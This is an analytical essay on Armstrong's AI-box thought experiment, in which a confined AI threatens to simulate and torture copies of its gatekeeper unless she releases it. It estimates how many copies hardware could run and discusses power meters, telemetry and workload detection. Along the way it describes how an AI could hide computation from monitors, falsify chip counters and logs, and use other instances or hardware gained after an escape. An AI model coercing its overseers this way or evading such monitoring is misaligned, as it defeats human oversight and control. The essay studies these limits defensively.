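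*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports a live version in which 20 friends and colleagues of one author chatted with an imitation built from ten years of the author's messages. When the alternative was another friend pretending to be the author, the judges took the machine for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When the alternative was the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result differs statistically from chance. The game also sets a topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to keep players from asking questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would expose an imitation without the person's memories.

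An AI rehearsing its arguments could therefore get some use out of a model like this, especially if it had years of the gatekeeper's messages, though it would learn more about people like her than about her specifically. These tests rate only the model's outputs, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model had any conscious experience.

### How many imitations one server could run

Language models of the size in these tests need little computing power. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion parameters, needs about 5.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. An imitation that writes five tokens a second, faster than most people talk, needs 2.7 × 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. That is 3,700 times less than the standard estimate for a brain and 37 times less than the low one. The eight-GPU server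 has the processing power to run about 30,000 such imitations at once.

Memory lowers the number to about 1,200 conversations. The model's parameters take 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, and all the imitations can share them. The interview transcript, which is the same for every imitation of one woman, adds about two gigabytes in all. Each conversation also needs its own working memory, which comes to half a gigabyte if we assume a quarter of a megabyte per token and 2,000 tokens for a five-minute exchange. The server has 640 gigabytes in total.

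The real number might be several times lower than this estimate, because chips seldom reach their peak rate and the AI itself also needs computing power, or several times higher with a smaller model like the one Guo and colleagues used. Either way, it is far above the server's cap for faithful copies, which was eight by processing power and zero by memory. In 30 days the server could run about ten million five-minute conversations with imitations of the gatekeeper. That is more than the "several million" copies in Armstrong's threat, so if imitations counted as copies, the hardware limits would not protect her.

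### Could a coarse copy notice what it lacks?

Whether coarse copies count depends partly on what it would be like to be one. Suppose the gatekeeper tries to check whether she is a copy by recalling the kitchen in her childhood home, the street outside and the family who lived opposite, then looking at the grain of the desk and listening to the fan. A model built from her messages would have no memory of the kitchen, and if it takes in only text, it couldn't see the desk or hear the fan. On this argument, a coarse copy would notice gaps in its memory or perception, so someone who finds detail wherever she turns her attention can conclude that she isn't one.

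But whoever builds the model also decides what it will say when it checks. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that one can often trace what an AI system says about itself to a particular stage of training, and that anyone who thinks the statement also tracks something inside the system has to show this separately. The AI could train its imitation on thousands of examples of people saying that their memories feel complete, and the imitation would then say so too, whether or not it had any memories. People also overlook a good deal that is missing. Each eye has a blind spot that people almost never notice, and dreamers seldom find it odd that a room has no far wall.

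If the imitation has no experience and merely produces the sentence "nothing is missing", the reply doesn't show much. Nobody in the machine is then mistaken, and the gatekeeper, who is having an experience, can't be that program. She didn't learn that she can see the desk by hearing herself say so. This argument is less convincing to someone who thinks human certainty about experience is itself just a judgement the brain produces, because on that view the gatekeeper differs less from a well-built imitation than it seems.

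The more awkward case is the dreamer, a model whose experience is real but thin and who is convinced that it is rich. Elga's rule applies only to predicaments that feel exactly alike, and it isn't obvious whether a thin experience that seems rich to its owner feels the same as a rich one. If it does, the AI might need very little hardware per copy.

Still, the conviction can't be enough by itself. A server could run billions of copies of a one-line program that prints "I remember everything clearly", and nobody should suspect that she is one of those. The model has to do some actual remembering and seeing, and each check it really performs, rather than just claims to have performed, takes more computing power. A text-only model of the kind in these tests seems to me far too limited to be mistaken for a waking person in a room. The argument is much less secure against something in between,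 such as a purpose-built model that reproduces her vision and recent memory with a hundredth of the computing power of a whole brain. Nobody has built such a model or knows how it would feel.

Better hardware figures won't remove this doubt. If the gatekeeper is sure that the AI is running 1,200 imitations and thinks there is a 5% chance that their experience is just like hers, her credence that she is one of them is almost exactly 5%. Halving the server's memory would hardly change it.

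### What a text terminal can reveal about her

A faithful copy also requires information about the gatekeeper, which an AI that knows her only from what she types may not have. Several of Armstrong's first readers raised this objection, and one compared extrapolating a person from a bit of small talk to compressing a film into a few hundred bytes.

If the gatekeeper types 40 words a minute for the whole five minutes, she produces 1,200 characters, at six characters a word including spaces. At eight bits each, that is 9,600 bits, though the true information content is lower because English is predictable. Landauer estimated that a person holds about 10^9 bits in long-term memory, roughly 100,000 times those 9,600 bits.

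The AI might hope to make up the difference by guessing, running a great many different versions of her in the hope that one is right. A counting argument shows how little this gains. Say there are 2^k people she might be, all equally likely given everything the AI knows about people in general. It receives b bits from her, so there are at most 2^b different messages it could have received. For each message it can try at most N different versions. Altogether its guesses can cover no more than N × 2^b of the 2^k people, so the chance that any of them is right is at most

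N × 2^b / 2^k.

Suppose k is 10^9, b is 9,600 and N is 950 billion, or about 2^40. This N is the largest number of five-minute runs that the processors of Colossus 2 could complete in 30 days, using the low estimate of computing power per copy. A month of computing at the world's largest AI data centre therefore contributes about 40 bits, as much as the gatekeeper reveals by typing five characters. The AI would still be short by more than 999 million bits.

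| What the AI has seen | Bits, at most | Share of 10^9 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of her typing | 9,600 | 0.001% |
| Two hours of her typing | 230,000 | 0.02% |
| Her answers to 500 questions, about 128,000 characters in the dataset that Peng and colleagues used | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Ten years of private messages, 1.16 million tokens in the archive that Guo and colleagues used, at 17 bits per token | 20 million | 2% |

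The value of k is very uncertain, for the same reasons as the size of the person-specific data, and a copy might not need memories that she never calls to mind during the conversation. But the argument holds even if k is far below 10^9, as long as what she experiences in those five minutes contains somewhat over 40 bits more information than what she types. The look of the room, the ache in her back and whatever she thinks of saying but doesn't type must come to far more than that.

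Additional text also seems to help less and less. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Guo and colleagues' imitations stopped improving after about eight years of messages. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. Longer extracts didn't systematically reduce the errors, and providing posts wasn't consistently better than providing no text. The models did worst on people with unusually high or low scores, whom they often placed near the middle.

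The limit applies to everything the AI knows about her, though, and the conversation may be the smallest part of that. Singling out one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits, so a few typed sentences could be enough to match her to a file the AI already has. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants now connect to people's message archives. A gatekeeper has revealed more than she types if she has published a lot or if her employer's records were within the AI's reach.

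Even so, such files contain her outputs and have the same bottleneck as the diary. A map of her synapses would avoid it, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe synapse-level mapping as inherently destructive. Technicians fix the brain chemically after death and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. The largest piece of human brain imaged this way is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Nobody could have mapped a living gatekeeper's brain with present methods.

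This should not reassure her much. Suppose that before the conversation she tosses a coin 100 times, writes down the results and keeps them secret. By the same formula, the chance that any of 950 billion guesses matches her sheet is less than one in 10^18, so practically no copy can match her. But a simulated gatekeeper could have a different sheet of coin tosses, so she can't tell from her sheet whether she is the real one. Strictly, Elga's rule no longer applies, but it is hard to see why a difference she can't interpret should reassure her. The same is true of the untyped details of her childhood.

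The data limit therefore refutes the claim by Armstrong's AI that it has reproduced this particular woman. It doesn't rule out that the AI has invented other gatekeepers, with other pasts, who sit at a terminal and hear the same threat. An invented gatekeeper whose experience is as rich as a real person's needs as much processing power as a faithful copy, so the processing cap covers her too. She may need less memory, because the AI could regenerate her synapses from a random seed, as CerebroSim does. The AI would need no information about the real gatekeeper to do this, but it would need a way to turn random numbers into a working human mind with a coherent past, which nobody has.

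## Which machines, and which stretch of time, does the budget have to cover?

The processing cap covers invented gatekeepers as well as copies of the real one, but only those that the AI could have run on hardware the gatekeeper has counted. If the AI has had more than one machine, the F × T in the limit on completed runs becomes a sum,

F₁ × T₁ + F₂ × T₂ + ...,

with each machine's rate multiplied by the time the AI had it. If she leaves out a machine, the cap comes out too low and she may wrongly conclude that she is the original. If she overrates one, the cap only comes out too high. She should therefore fill in the sum with ceilings, which the hardware can't exceed, and avoid estimates of what it probably did.

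| What she needs to know | Ceiling or estimate | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Peak processing rate | Ceiling | The chip's specification, read for its fastest number format |
| Installed memory and disks | Ceiling | A count of the parts |
| Rating of the power supply | Ceiling on energy, but not on work | She needs the energy per operation to convert one into the other |
| Running time | Ceiling, if she counts from the day the machine arrived | The machine's own logs are weaker evidence, because the AI may have altered them |
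| Energy per operation | Estimate | The number format, the numbers themselves and the chip's voltage |
| Utilisation, the share of the time that the processors were busy | Estimate | Counters on the chip |
| Software efficiency | Estimate | The best program anyone has written so far |
| That there are no other machines | Assumption | Whether the AI has ever had, or reached, any other hardware |

Real programs run far below a chip's peak speed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, got 247 trillion 16-bit operations a second out of an NVIDIA A100, an older chip than the H100, against a published peak of 312 trillion. In 8-bit arithmetic they got 308 trillion out of 624 trillion. A gatekeeper who halved her 8-bit cap on that evidence would be assuming that the AI can't write a more efficient program than theirs.

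Utilisation has a different problem because the chip itself reports it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes a tenant, who controls only the programs he runs on someone else's machine, from an operator, who controls all the machine's software. An AI that has stayed inside its own program is in the tenant's position, but one that has taken over the operating system is in the operator's and could make the counters show whatever it liked. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), checks that rely on the chip need "secure boot", which lets a chip run only approved system software, and nobody should be able to disable it without leaving traces. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signs of activity in timing and memory measurements that don't require trusted firmware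 or counters. These are statistical signs that a chip is busy, so they don't give her a count of operations either. Unless she trusts the counters, she should assume that the processors were busy all the time.

### What a power meter can rule out

A meter outside the machine avoids this problem, because the AI can't edit the reading. Over any period the machine uses an amount of energy

E = r × C + E₀,

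where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation, and E₀ is the energy that goes on everything else, such as idling and cooling. The meter gives only E. Since C can't exceed E divided by the smallest possible r, the reading does limit the total work. The limit is loose because r depends on what the program does.

On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 0.79 trillionths of a joule per operation for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros and 19.5 trillionths for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers chosen to use a lot of energy. The number format accounted for a factor of 13.5 of the difference, and the values of the numbers for nearly a factor of two. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power between 1.8 × 10^17 and 4.6 × 10^18 operations on that chip, or between 0.6 and 15 five-minute conversations at the standard estimate.

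The earlier figure of 19,000 runs for 2,000 kilowatt-hours assumed the server's 16-bit efficiency. The most efficient extra work that Kimpson and colleagues could add to an A100 used 0.51 trillionths of a joule per operation. At that rate, the same electricity would be enough for 47,000 runs.

Their main question was how much computing a data-centre operator could hide from an inspector with a meter. The operator declares some work and may secretly run more. In the gatekeeper's case, the AI's own thinking and typing are the declared work, and any copies would be the hidden work.

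To cheat, the operator runs the declared work on numbers that take little energy. The inspector doesn't know this and has to allow for expensive ones, so the operator can spend the difference on something else. It can do the same with overhead, by keeping it lower than the inspector has to allow for. The hidden operations can number at most

[(r_high − r_low) × C_declared + ΔE₀] / r_hidden,

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible costs of a declared operation, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about the overhead, and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

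In the worst case, this came to 1.16 times everything the A100 could do in the declared 16-bit format, which is possible because hidden work may use the faster 8-bit format. In their own attempt to hide work, Kimpson and colleagues used 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Even on a chip with no declared work, the 41-watt uncertainty about its overhead could hide work using about a quarter of its capacity.

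The worst case falls to 0.34 if the inspector can also repeat the declared work on similar chips. This requires knowing the monitored chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method of establishing it is ready for use. The worst case falls to 0.059 if the inspector also assumes, among other things, that the hidden work resembles one of two language-model computations that Kimpson and colleagues measured. A gatekeeper worried about simulated brains has no grounds for that assumption.

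If these fractions held for the eight-GPU server, 0.34 would leave room for about 23,000 five-minute runs in 30 days, and 0.059 for about 4,000. A meter can show that the AI has exaggerated, but this kind of audit doesn't bring the number of possible runs close to zero.

### Recognising the work from outside

You can't tell what a machine was computing from its total energy use, but the way its current rises and falls gives some indication. Researchers have studied this mainly to catch developers who secretly train a model while claiming only to run one (inference).

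Rahman and Tajdari used the readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200, so they didn't have to rely on the chip's own readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered a meter for an entire data centre and tested their method on simulated power data. The method tracks the rhythm of large training runs, which alternate between computing and communicating about once a second, even as that rhythm drifts. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also put a probe on one H200, but fitted the detector only to recordings of permitted work, so it flags anything that looks different.

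| Method | Undisguised work | Training disguised as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: the chip's own readings, on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy in identifying training | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: current into one GPU | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
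| Kimpson and colleagues: meter for a simulated data centre | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day, against the most effective disguise |
| Kimpson: current into one GPU, compared with recordings of permitted work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected |

The first three methods look for training, but a simulated brain might resemble neither training nor inference. Kimpson's approach suits the gatekeeper better because it needs no example of the forbidden work. Used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds of the start. The eight-GPU server would need about 38 seconds to run a five-minute conversation at eight times real time. If a brain simulation stands out from the AI's usual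 work as clearly as training does, the monitor should catch it before the conversation ends. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours, though, the gatekeeper would have about 80 alarms to investigate each month, and any of them might be a copy.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which Kimpson used to set the alarm threshold. It contained 340 five-second windows. Adding 18 windows of training to it made the monitor miss one of the hidden training runs completely, without raising extra alarms that would have revealed the fault. An AI that knew when the gatekeeper was making this recording could run copies during it, and the monitor might then treat copies as normal.

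An inspector can expose some faults by running training on the chip and checking whether the alarm goes off. That test missed this fault because the monitor still flagged ordinary training. The gatekeeper can't do an equivalent test, because nobody has a faithful copy of a person to run.

Hiding also reduces speed. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. If disguising its copies slowed an AI by a similar amount, it could complete as few as a third as many runs, which would still be about 23,000 instead of 69,000.

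### Subtracting the AI's own work

The AI itself uses part of the machine, which she can subtract from the budget. Suppose it is a language model with 250 billion parameters running on the eight-GPU server. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 500 of the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Each token takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP, so typing five tokens a second uses 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.03% of the server's processing rate. If the AI also pursues many lines of thought at once, at 1,000 tokens a second in total, it uses about 6%.

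Subtracting 6% lowers the limit from 69,000 runs in 30 days to about 65,000. The AI would have had to use more than 99.998% of the server's capacity on itself for the whole month to leave too little for a single five-minute run.

The memory it occupies makes more difference. An AI that could compress the gatekeeper's synapses might otherwise have fitted one copy's voltages, which take 344 gigabytes, into GPU memory. With 140 gigabytes left, the voltages fit only if the AI stores each one in one byte instead of four.

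But the AI doesn't have to stay loaded. Before the conversation, it could have arranged for a program to move its parameters to disk, run some copies and load it again afterwards. The gatekeeper can subtract its memory only for periods when she knows it was running, such as when it answers her. Otherwise she should subtract the least it could have used, which may be nothing. Kimpson and colleagues face the same difficulty with their operator. They assume the declared work ran, and point out that a power meter can't confirm it.

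### Earlier time on the training cluster

The AI was trained before it was confined, and its training probably used far more computing than the server can supply. Rahman and Tajdari mention a US executive order that, from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The eight-GPU server would need about 400 years to perform that many operations.

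At the standard estimate, 1% of 10^26 operations would cover 3.3 million five-minute conversations, about as many as Armstrong's AI claimed. An audit of the cluster's electricity use would probably not reveal a loss that small, because even the tightest bound Kimpson and colleagues derived for one chip left 5.9% unaccounted for.

This gap affects the claim that copies exist more than it affects the punishment. A copy that ran last year counts as much as one running now, because a person couldn't tell which one they were, just as Elga's O'Leary can't tell which of his two wakings he is in. Any punishment of the earlier copy would also have had to run on the cluster, before the AI lost access to it. The entire 10^26 operations would cover only three punishments of a thousand years each, or about 28 million of an hour each.

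It isn't clear how the AI could have done any of this. A model in training can normally run only what its developers' software allows, so it would have had to write and launch a brain simulation without anyone noticing. It would also have had to do so before it knew who would guard it, so it would have had to invent most of the simulated gatekeepers. Job records from the people who ran the cluster would be better evidence than anything she could measure on the server.

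### Other instances and attached storage

Developers often run many instances of one model. Another instance, on hardware the gatekeeper has never seen, could simulate gatekeepers without any contact with the AI in the box. It wouldn't need to know whether the real gatekeeper refused, because the threat is against copies who refuse, and it would see their answers itself. One commenter under Armstrong's post suggested that other AIs with the same goals might do this to help AIs like themselves get released. This gap affects both claims. Switching off the machine in front of the gatekeeper wouldn't stop the copies on other hardware or their punishment.

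She also can't expect anyone to have found all the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well inspectors could enforce an international AI agreement. It finds that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A site just below that size would have the processing power for about 10,000 real-time copies at the standard estimate, but its GPU memory would hold only about eight copies of 100 terabytes each. In 30 days, those eight could complete 69,000 five-minute runs. The paper also reports that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

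Attached storage is a smaller gap, but it removes the server's strongest limit. With 100 terabytes of outside storage, the server could go from running no copies to running just under 900 conversations a month. This mainly affects the claim that copies exist, because a copy running from outside storage would be at least ten times slower than real time, and a thousand years of punishment would take at least ten thousand years. However, the AI could save a copy's state after the conversation and resume it later on another machine, which would help it carry out the punishment if it escaped.

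To rule out outside machines and storage, the gatekeeper has to know what passes through every cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a tap on each data connection between a cluster and the outside. The taps would compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, so that an auditor could later demand the original traffic and check that it matched. Another device would remove signals that hashing can't deal with, such as messages hidden in the timing of the traffic. The method covers only connections that have been tapped. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

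OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, so the gatekeeper is only assuming that the AI is confined.

### Hardware the AI does not have yet

The AI could also threaten to run and torture the copies on hardware that it acquires after an escape, as a commenter under Armstrong's post suggested. The server's specification doesn't limit this later punishment. Hardware acquired later can't run copies now, but the gatekeeper still has to consider that she might be a future copy reliving the conversation.

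Future hardware could be far larger than anything in use today. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, on top of the 200-fold gain in efficiency that current chip technology may still allow. With ten million times its present processing power, Colossus 2 could carry out a million of the thousand-year punishments in less than an hour, instead of about 900 years.

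So the gatekeeper has no useful upper limit on N for copies that might run after an escape. She has to estimate how likely it is that the AI will escape, get the hardware and then use it to simulate her. Under Elga's rule, her credence that she is one of those later copies can't exceed that probability, however many the AI would run.

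## Does the cap still hold if the gatekeeper might be one of the copies?

The gatekeeper worked out her cap from a specification sheet, a count of the parts and a power meter. If she is a copy, a program supplies what she sees of all three. It can make the meter show 10.2 kilowatts or 946 megawatts, so she can't learn anything from the reading about the machine that runs her. Her argument also seems circular, because she relies on the meter to conclude that she is real, but can trust it only if she is.

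Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argues that the computers simulated people see are a poor guide to the computer that runs them, which may use different materials and even obey different physical laws. A host must be as powerful as any computer it simulates, but Birch argues that it may be simulating only one observer's experience of looking at a powerful computer, so what the observer sees doesn't set even a lower limit on the host's power. The gatekeeper needs an upper limit, which is even harder to infer because a very large machine can easily display a small one.

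### When the copies are exact duplicates

Armstrong's AI claims that its copies replicate Dave's experiences perfectly, and this gives the gatekeeper her best reply. Suppose there are N copies, each sees exactly what the real gatekeeper sees, and all of them run on the machine in the real room. Then she can reason as follows:

1. All N + 1 candidates see the same reading.
2. The real gatekeeper's reading is true, because she is looking at a real meter attached to a real machine.
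3. So the machine in the real room is as small as the reading indicates. Any candidate can conclude this, since it doesn't depend on which of them she is.
4. The copies run on that machine, so N can't exceed the cap. If the cap is zero, there are no copies, and whoever is reasoning this way is the original.

This argument is not circular, because the gatekeeper assumes only that somebody with exactly her experiences is looking at a real meter, not that she is. If the cap is eight instead of zero, the same reasoning gives at most eight copies, so her credence that she is the original is at least one in nine. Neither the cap nor this argument covers copies run on outside machines or later ones.

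Elga defends the same kind of partial trust. If Dr. Evil fills his battlestation with brains in vats, he knows about them only because he remembers installing them. Elga argues that he can trust what this memory implies about Dr. Evil without trusting that he is Dr. Evil, so relying on it doesn't commit him to believing that he isn't one of the brains. Similarly, someone who knows that her childhood memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear came from another person should be confident that somebody held such a bear and that it wasn't her.

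The copies' experiences must match the original's wherever she relies on hers. Birch imagines a person who knows that a brain in a vat shares all her experiences except the colour of bananas. If she can't tell which one she is, she no longer knows what colour bananas are, though her other beliefs about the world are unaffected. A gatekeeper could still rely on the cap if her copies saw bananas differently, but not if they saw a different power reading.

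### A large machine that shows people a small one

Suppose an AI on a machine the size of Colossus 2 invents people who sit in a locked room beside an eight-GPU server. They don't duplicate the person guarding the large machine, who sees a data centre. The second step of the reply then fails, because the server the invented people see isn't the machine that runs them. But a real gatekeeper elsewhere may be sitting beside a real eight-GPU server, and she has the same evidence about the hardware as they do.

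Elga's indifference principle doesn't strictly cover invented people whose pasts differ from the gatekeeper's, so she needs a looser rule to count them. Under that rule, she gives equal credence to being each person in her world who sees a small machine and hears the threat, if their differences don't help show who is real.

Let R be the number of real gatekeepers of small machines. If each small machine runs k copies on average, there are kR copies on small machines. If there are r large machines for each real gatekeeper, and each runs K people who see a small one, there are another rKR people. The total is R(1 + k + rK), of whom R are real, so a gatekeeper's credence that she is real is

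1 / (1 + k + rK).

If one small machine in a hundred runs a copy (k = 0.01) and there are no large machines, her credence is 99%. If there is also one large machine for every million real gatekeepers (r = 10^-6), and each large machine runs a million people (K = 10^6), then rK = 1 and her credence falls to 1/2.01, just under one half.

In the table, k is 0.01 throughout and the values of K come from the limits for Colossus 2, with 1.1 million rounded down to 1 million.

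| Large machines per real gatekeeper (r) | K = 990 (copies that fit in GPU memory at 100 terabytes each) | K = 1 million (copies in real time, by processing rate) | K = 8.6 million (five-minute runs in 30 days, within memory) | K = 9.5 billion (five-minute runs in 30 days, by processing rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per billion | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% |
| One per million | 98.9% | 49.8% | 10.4% | 0.01% |
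| One per thousand | 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

The gatekeeper's measurements are informative only about k, the number of copies her server can run. If she proves that k is zero, the figure rises from 49.8% to 50%.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom (2003) applies this kind of counting to everybody. He assumes that a computer could support experiences like ours, and that a "posthuman" civilisation, with abilities far beyond present ones, could run enormous numbers of simulations of people like its ancestors. As Birch sets out the argument, at least one of three things must then be true: almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage, almost none that do are interested in running such simulations, or almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

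To see why, let f be the fraction of civilisations that reach the stage and g the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations. Suppose each of these runs n simulations, with about as many people in each as lived before the civilisation became posthuman. Simulated people then outnumber real ones by fgn to one, and the credence of being real is

1 / (1 + fgn),

which is the gatekeeper's formula with fg in place of r, n in place of K, and no k. According to *Simulation Inferences*, Bostrom estimates that simulating a world's history takes 10^33 to 10^36 operations and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 a second. Such a computer could run between a million and a billion histories every second, so fgn can be small only if f or g is almost zero.

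Bostrom also needs a rule that links the fraction of people who are simulated to a person's credence that she is simulated, and he defends it with an example about DNA. If 60% of people carry a sequence that has no observable effects, someone who knows only this should be 60% confident that she carries it. He thinks the same reasoning applies to being simulated, as long as people can't predict any difference between simulated and biological experiences.

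Birch objects that this is inconsistent. Bostrom needs good evidence about what computers can do, but he also has to suppose that people lack good evidence that they have real hands. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure how fast a planet-sized computer would run but unsure whether her own hands are real.

He then changes the DNA example so that only people without the sequence are reliably told the true fraction. Someone who hears "60%" now learns only that, if she lacks the sequence, 60% of people have it. If she has no prior reason to think she lacks it, she shouldn't take the figure at face value. If she does, that reason is evidence about herself, so she shouldn't set her credence by the fraction alone. From the meter, the gatekeeper likewise learns only that the machine is small if she is real.

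Birch accepts that someone could doubt whether they are simulated and still be confident about computers if an exact duplicate has the same evidence, as in the gatekeeper's four-step reply. He doesn't think this saves Bostrom's argument, because the people a posthuman civilisation simulated would hardly ever match a real person in every respect.

Birch's objection also weakens the threat. A gatekeeper who takes rK seriously must hold beliefs about how many large machines exist and what they run. If she is simulated, she formed those beliefs inside the simulation. An AI that argues "data centres big enough to simulate you exist, so you are probably in one" relies on the same sort of evidence that it asks her to distrust. One reply is that if her information is false, this is because she is simulated, so the AI is right anyway. Bostrom has offered a similar version of his argument, which adds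 "I am simulated" as a fourth possibility. Birch answers that this possibility leaves a simulated person with no known fraction on which to base a credence. For the gatekeeper, that means rK is unknown, not that it is zero.

### What could justify a value of r?

The mere possibility that large machines stage such rooms is not a reason to set r above zero. Elga distinguishes hypotheses in which a person's evidence has misled her about the world from hypotheses in which she is only mistaken about who or when she is. He thinks it reasonable to give the first kind very little credence, even if the evidence can't rule them out. A person also needs some grounds to doubt who or when she is.

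Elga illustrates such grounds with a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that they are all receiving input from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". The label gives him reason to wonder whether he is one of the brains. A gatekeeper who sees only a small server and a line of text has no comparable reason to suspect that they are a copy.

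Because r covers all of history, including copies made later, the gatekeeper can't estimate it just by counting the machines that exist now. Nobody is known to have run a faithful copy of a person, which suggests that r is zero at present, but estimating r over all of history requires a forecast of what later AIs will do.

Turchin assumes that AIs set on causing suffering are very rare, because producing one would take an unlikely mistake, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus in its goals. He also argues that if such AIs ran most of the minds in existence, a typical person would be in agony, and most people aren't. The gatekeeper can't take much reassurance from this, since Armstrong's AI leaves its copies unharmed until they refuse. The rarity assumption also covers only AIs that want to cause suffering, and an AI might simulate small rooms just because it wants to get out.

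Others expect simulations for more ordinary reasons. In the forum discussion *Are we so good to simulate*, one commenter thinks simulations run for science, or for bargaining between agents who can predict each other but can't communicate, are likely to carry considerable weight, but is very unsure how much. Another points out that when resources are finite and there are astronomically many things to do that take few resources, only a few of them will get done.

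Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom puts the probability that we are in a simulation at around 20%. As a rough comparison, this corresponds to rK = 0.25 if k is zero, or r = 2.5 × 10^-7 when K is a million. But Bostrom's figure covers simulations of every kind, most of which would have nothing to do with gatekeepers, so we can't use it to set r here.

K depends on how much of the world each simulation contains. At the standard estimate, Colossus 2 has the processing power to run 1.1 million lone gatekeepers in real time, but only 110 if each had to live in a working town of 10,000 people. Schwitzgebel (2024) calls the assumption that simulations are large question-begging unless something supports it, and discusses simulations that cover only a small region or a short time. A five-minute conversation in a locked room is about as small as a simulation can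 be.

If the gatekeeper is unsure of r, her answer depends heavily on whether she accepts the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers like her. Suppose she gives 90% to the hypothesis that no large machines do this and 10% to the hypothesis that rK is 1,000, with k still at 0.01. Her credence that she is real is then about 89% without the assumption and 1% with it.

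### Working out the host's size from inside

*Simulation Inferences* tries to infer the properties of the host computer from within a simulation. It assumes that a simulator must contain at least as much information as what it simulates. The observable universe has about 10^86 particles, so at a megabyte each, which the essay picks as a generous figure, the host would need about 10^92 bytes.

The estimate shrinks to the tiny volume mentioned earlier once the essay lets the simulator skip everything except one person's brain.

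Even a good lower bound on the host's size would not help the gatekeeper, who needs an upper bound. The essay also has to assume that the outer universe has laws of physics like ours, since radically different physics could invalidate any conclusion. It argues that this is the simpler assumption because nobody would have much reason to create a universe wholly unlike their own.

One of its suggestions could still help her a little. People inside a simulation can run computations that the simulator has no shortcut for, so the host has to do the work. The gatekeeper could make up a very large number, ask the server for its factors and check them by multiplying. If every simulated server had to run at its full 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, each room would need nine times as much computing as a brain alone, using the standard estimate for a brain. K for Colossus 2 would fall from 1.1 million to about 120,000.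 At the low estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s for a brain, it would fall 800-fold. But a program that controls what she sees might make the multiplication seem to come out right.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Teruji Thomas considers people who discover a laboratory that seems to run billions of simulations. If it only seems to, it is unclear what they should conclude. If it really does, this could make it less likely that they are simulated, because most simulations probably don't contain simulations of their own. Similarly, proof that the server in the gatekeeper's room was running many copies would raise k, but it would also be some evidence that no large machine was simulating the room.

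### Weatherson's criticism of the indifference principle

Weatherson thinks Elga's principle confuses two kinds of ignorance, which the economist Frank Knight called risk and uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has a comparable reason to put an exact number on the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks the question "which of these people am I?" is more like the nuclear one.

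He represents an uncertain belief by a range of probabilities, so treating the original and the duplicate alike requires only giving both the same range, which could be 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1.

Weatherson uses this idea against Elga's argument from the coin toss. In the variant where only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails, Elga says the person who wakes should still give heads a probability of 10%. Weatherson compares that person to Jane, whose friend Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows nothing about horses. At first she thinks the probability that the die landed on two is one in six. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win, so she knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, and her belief about the die becomes as vague as her belief about the horse. Similarly, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads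 if and only if he is Al.

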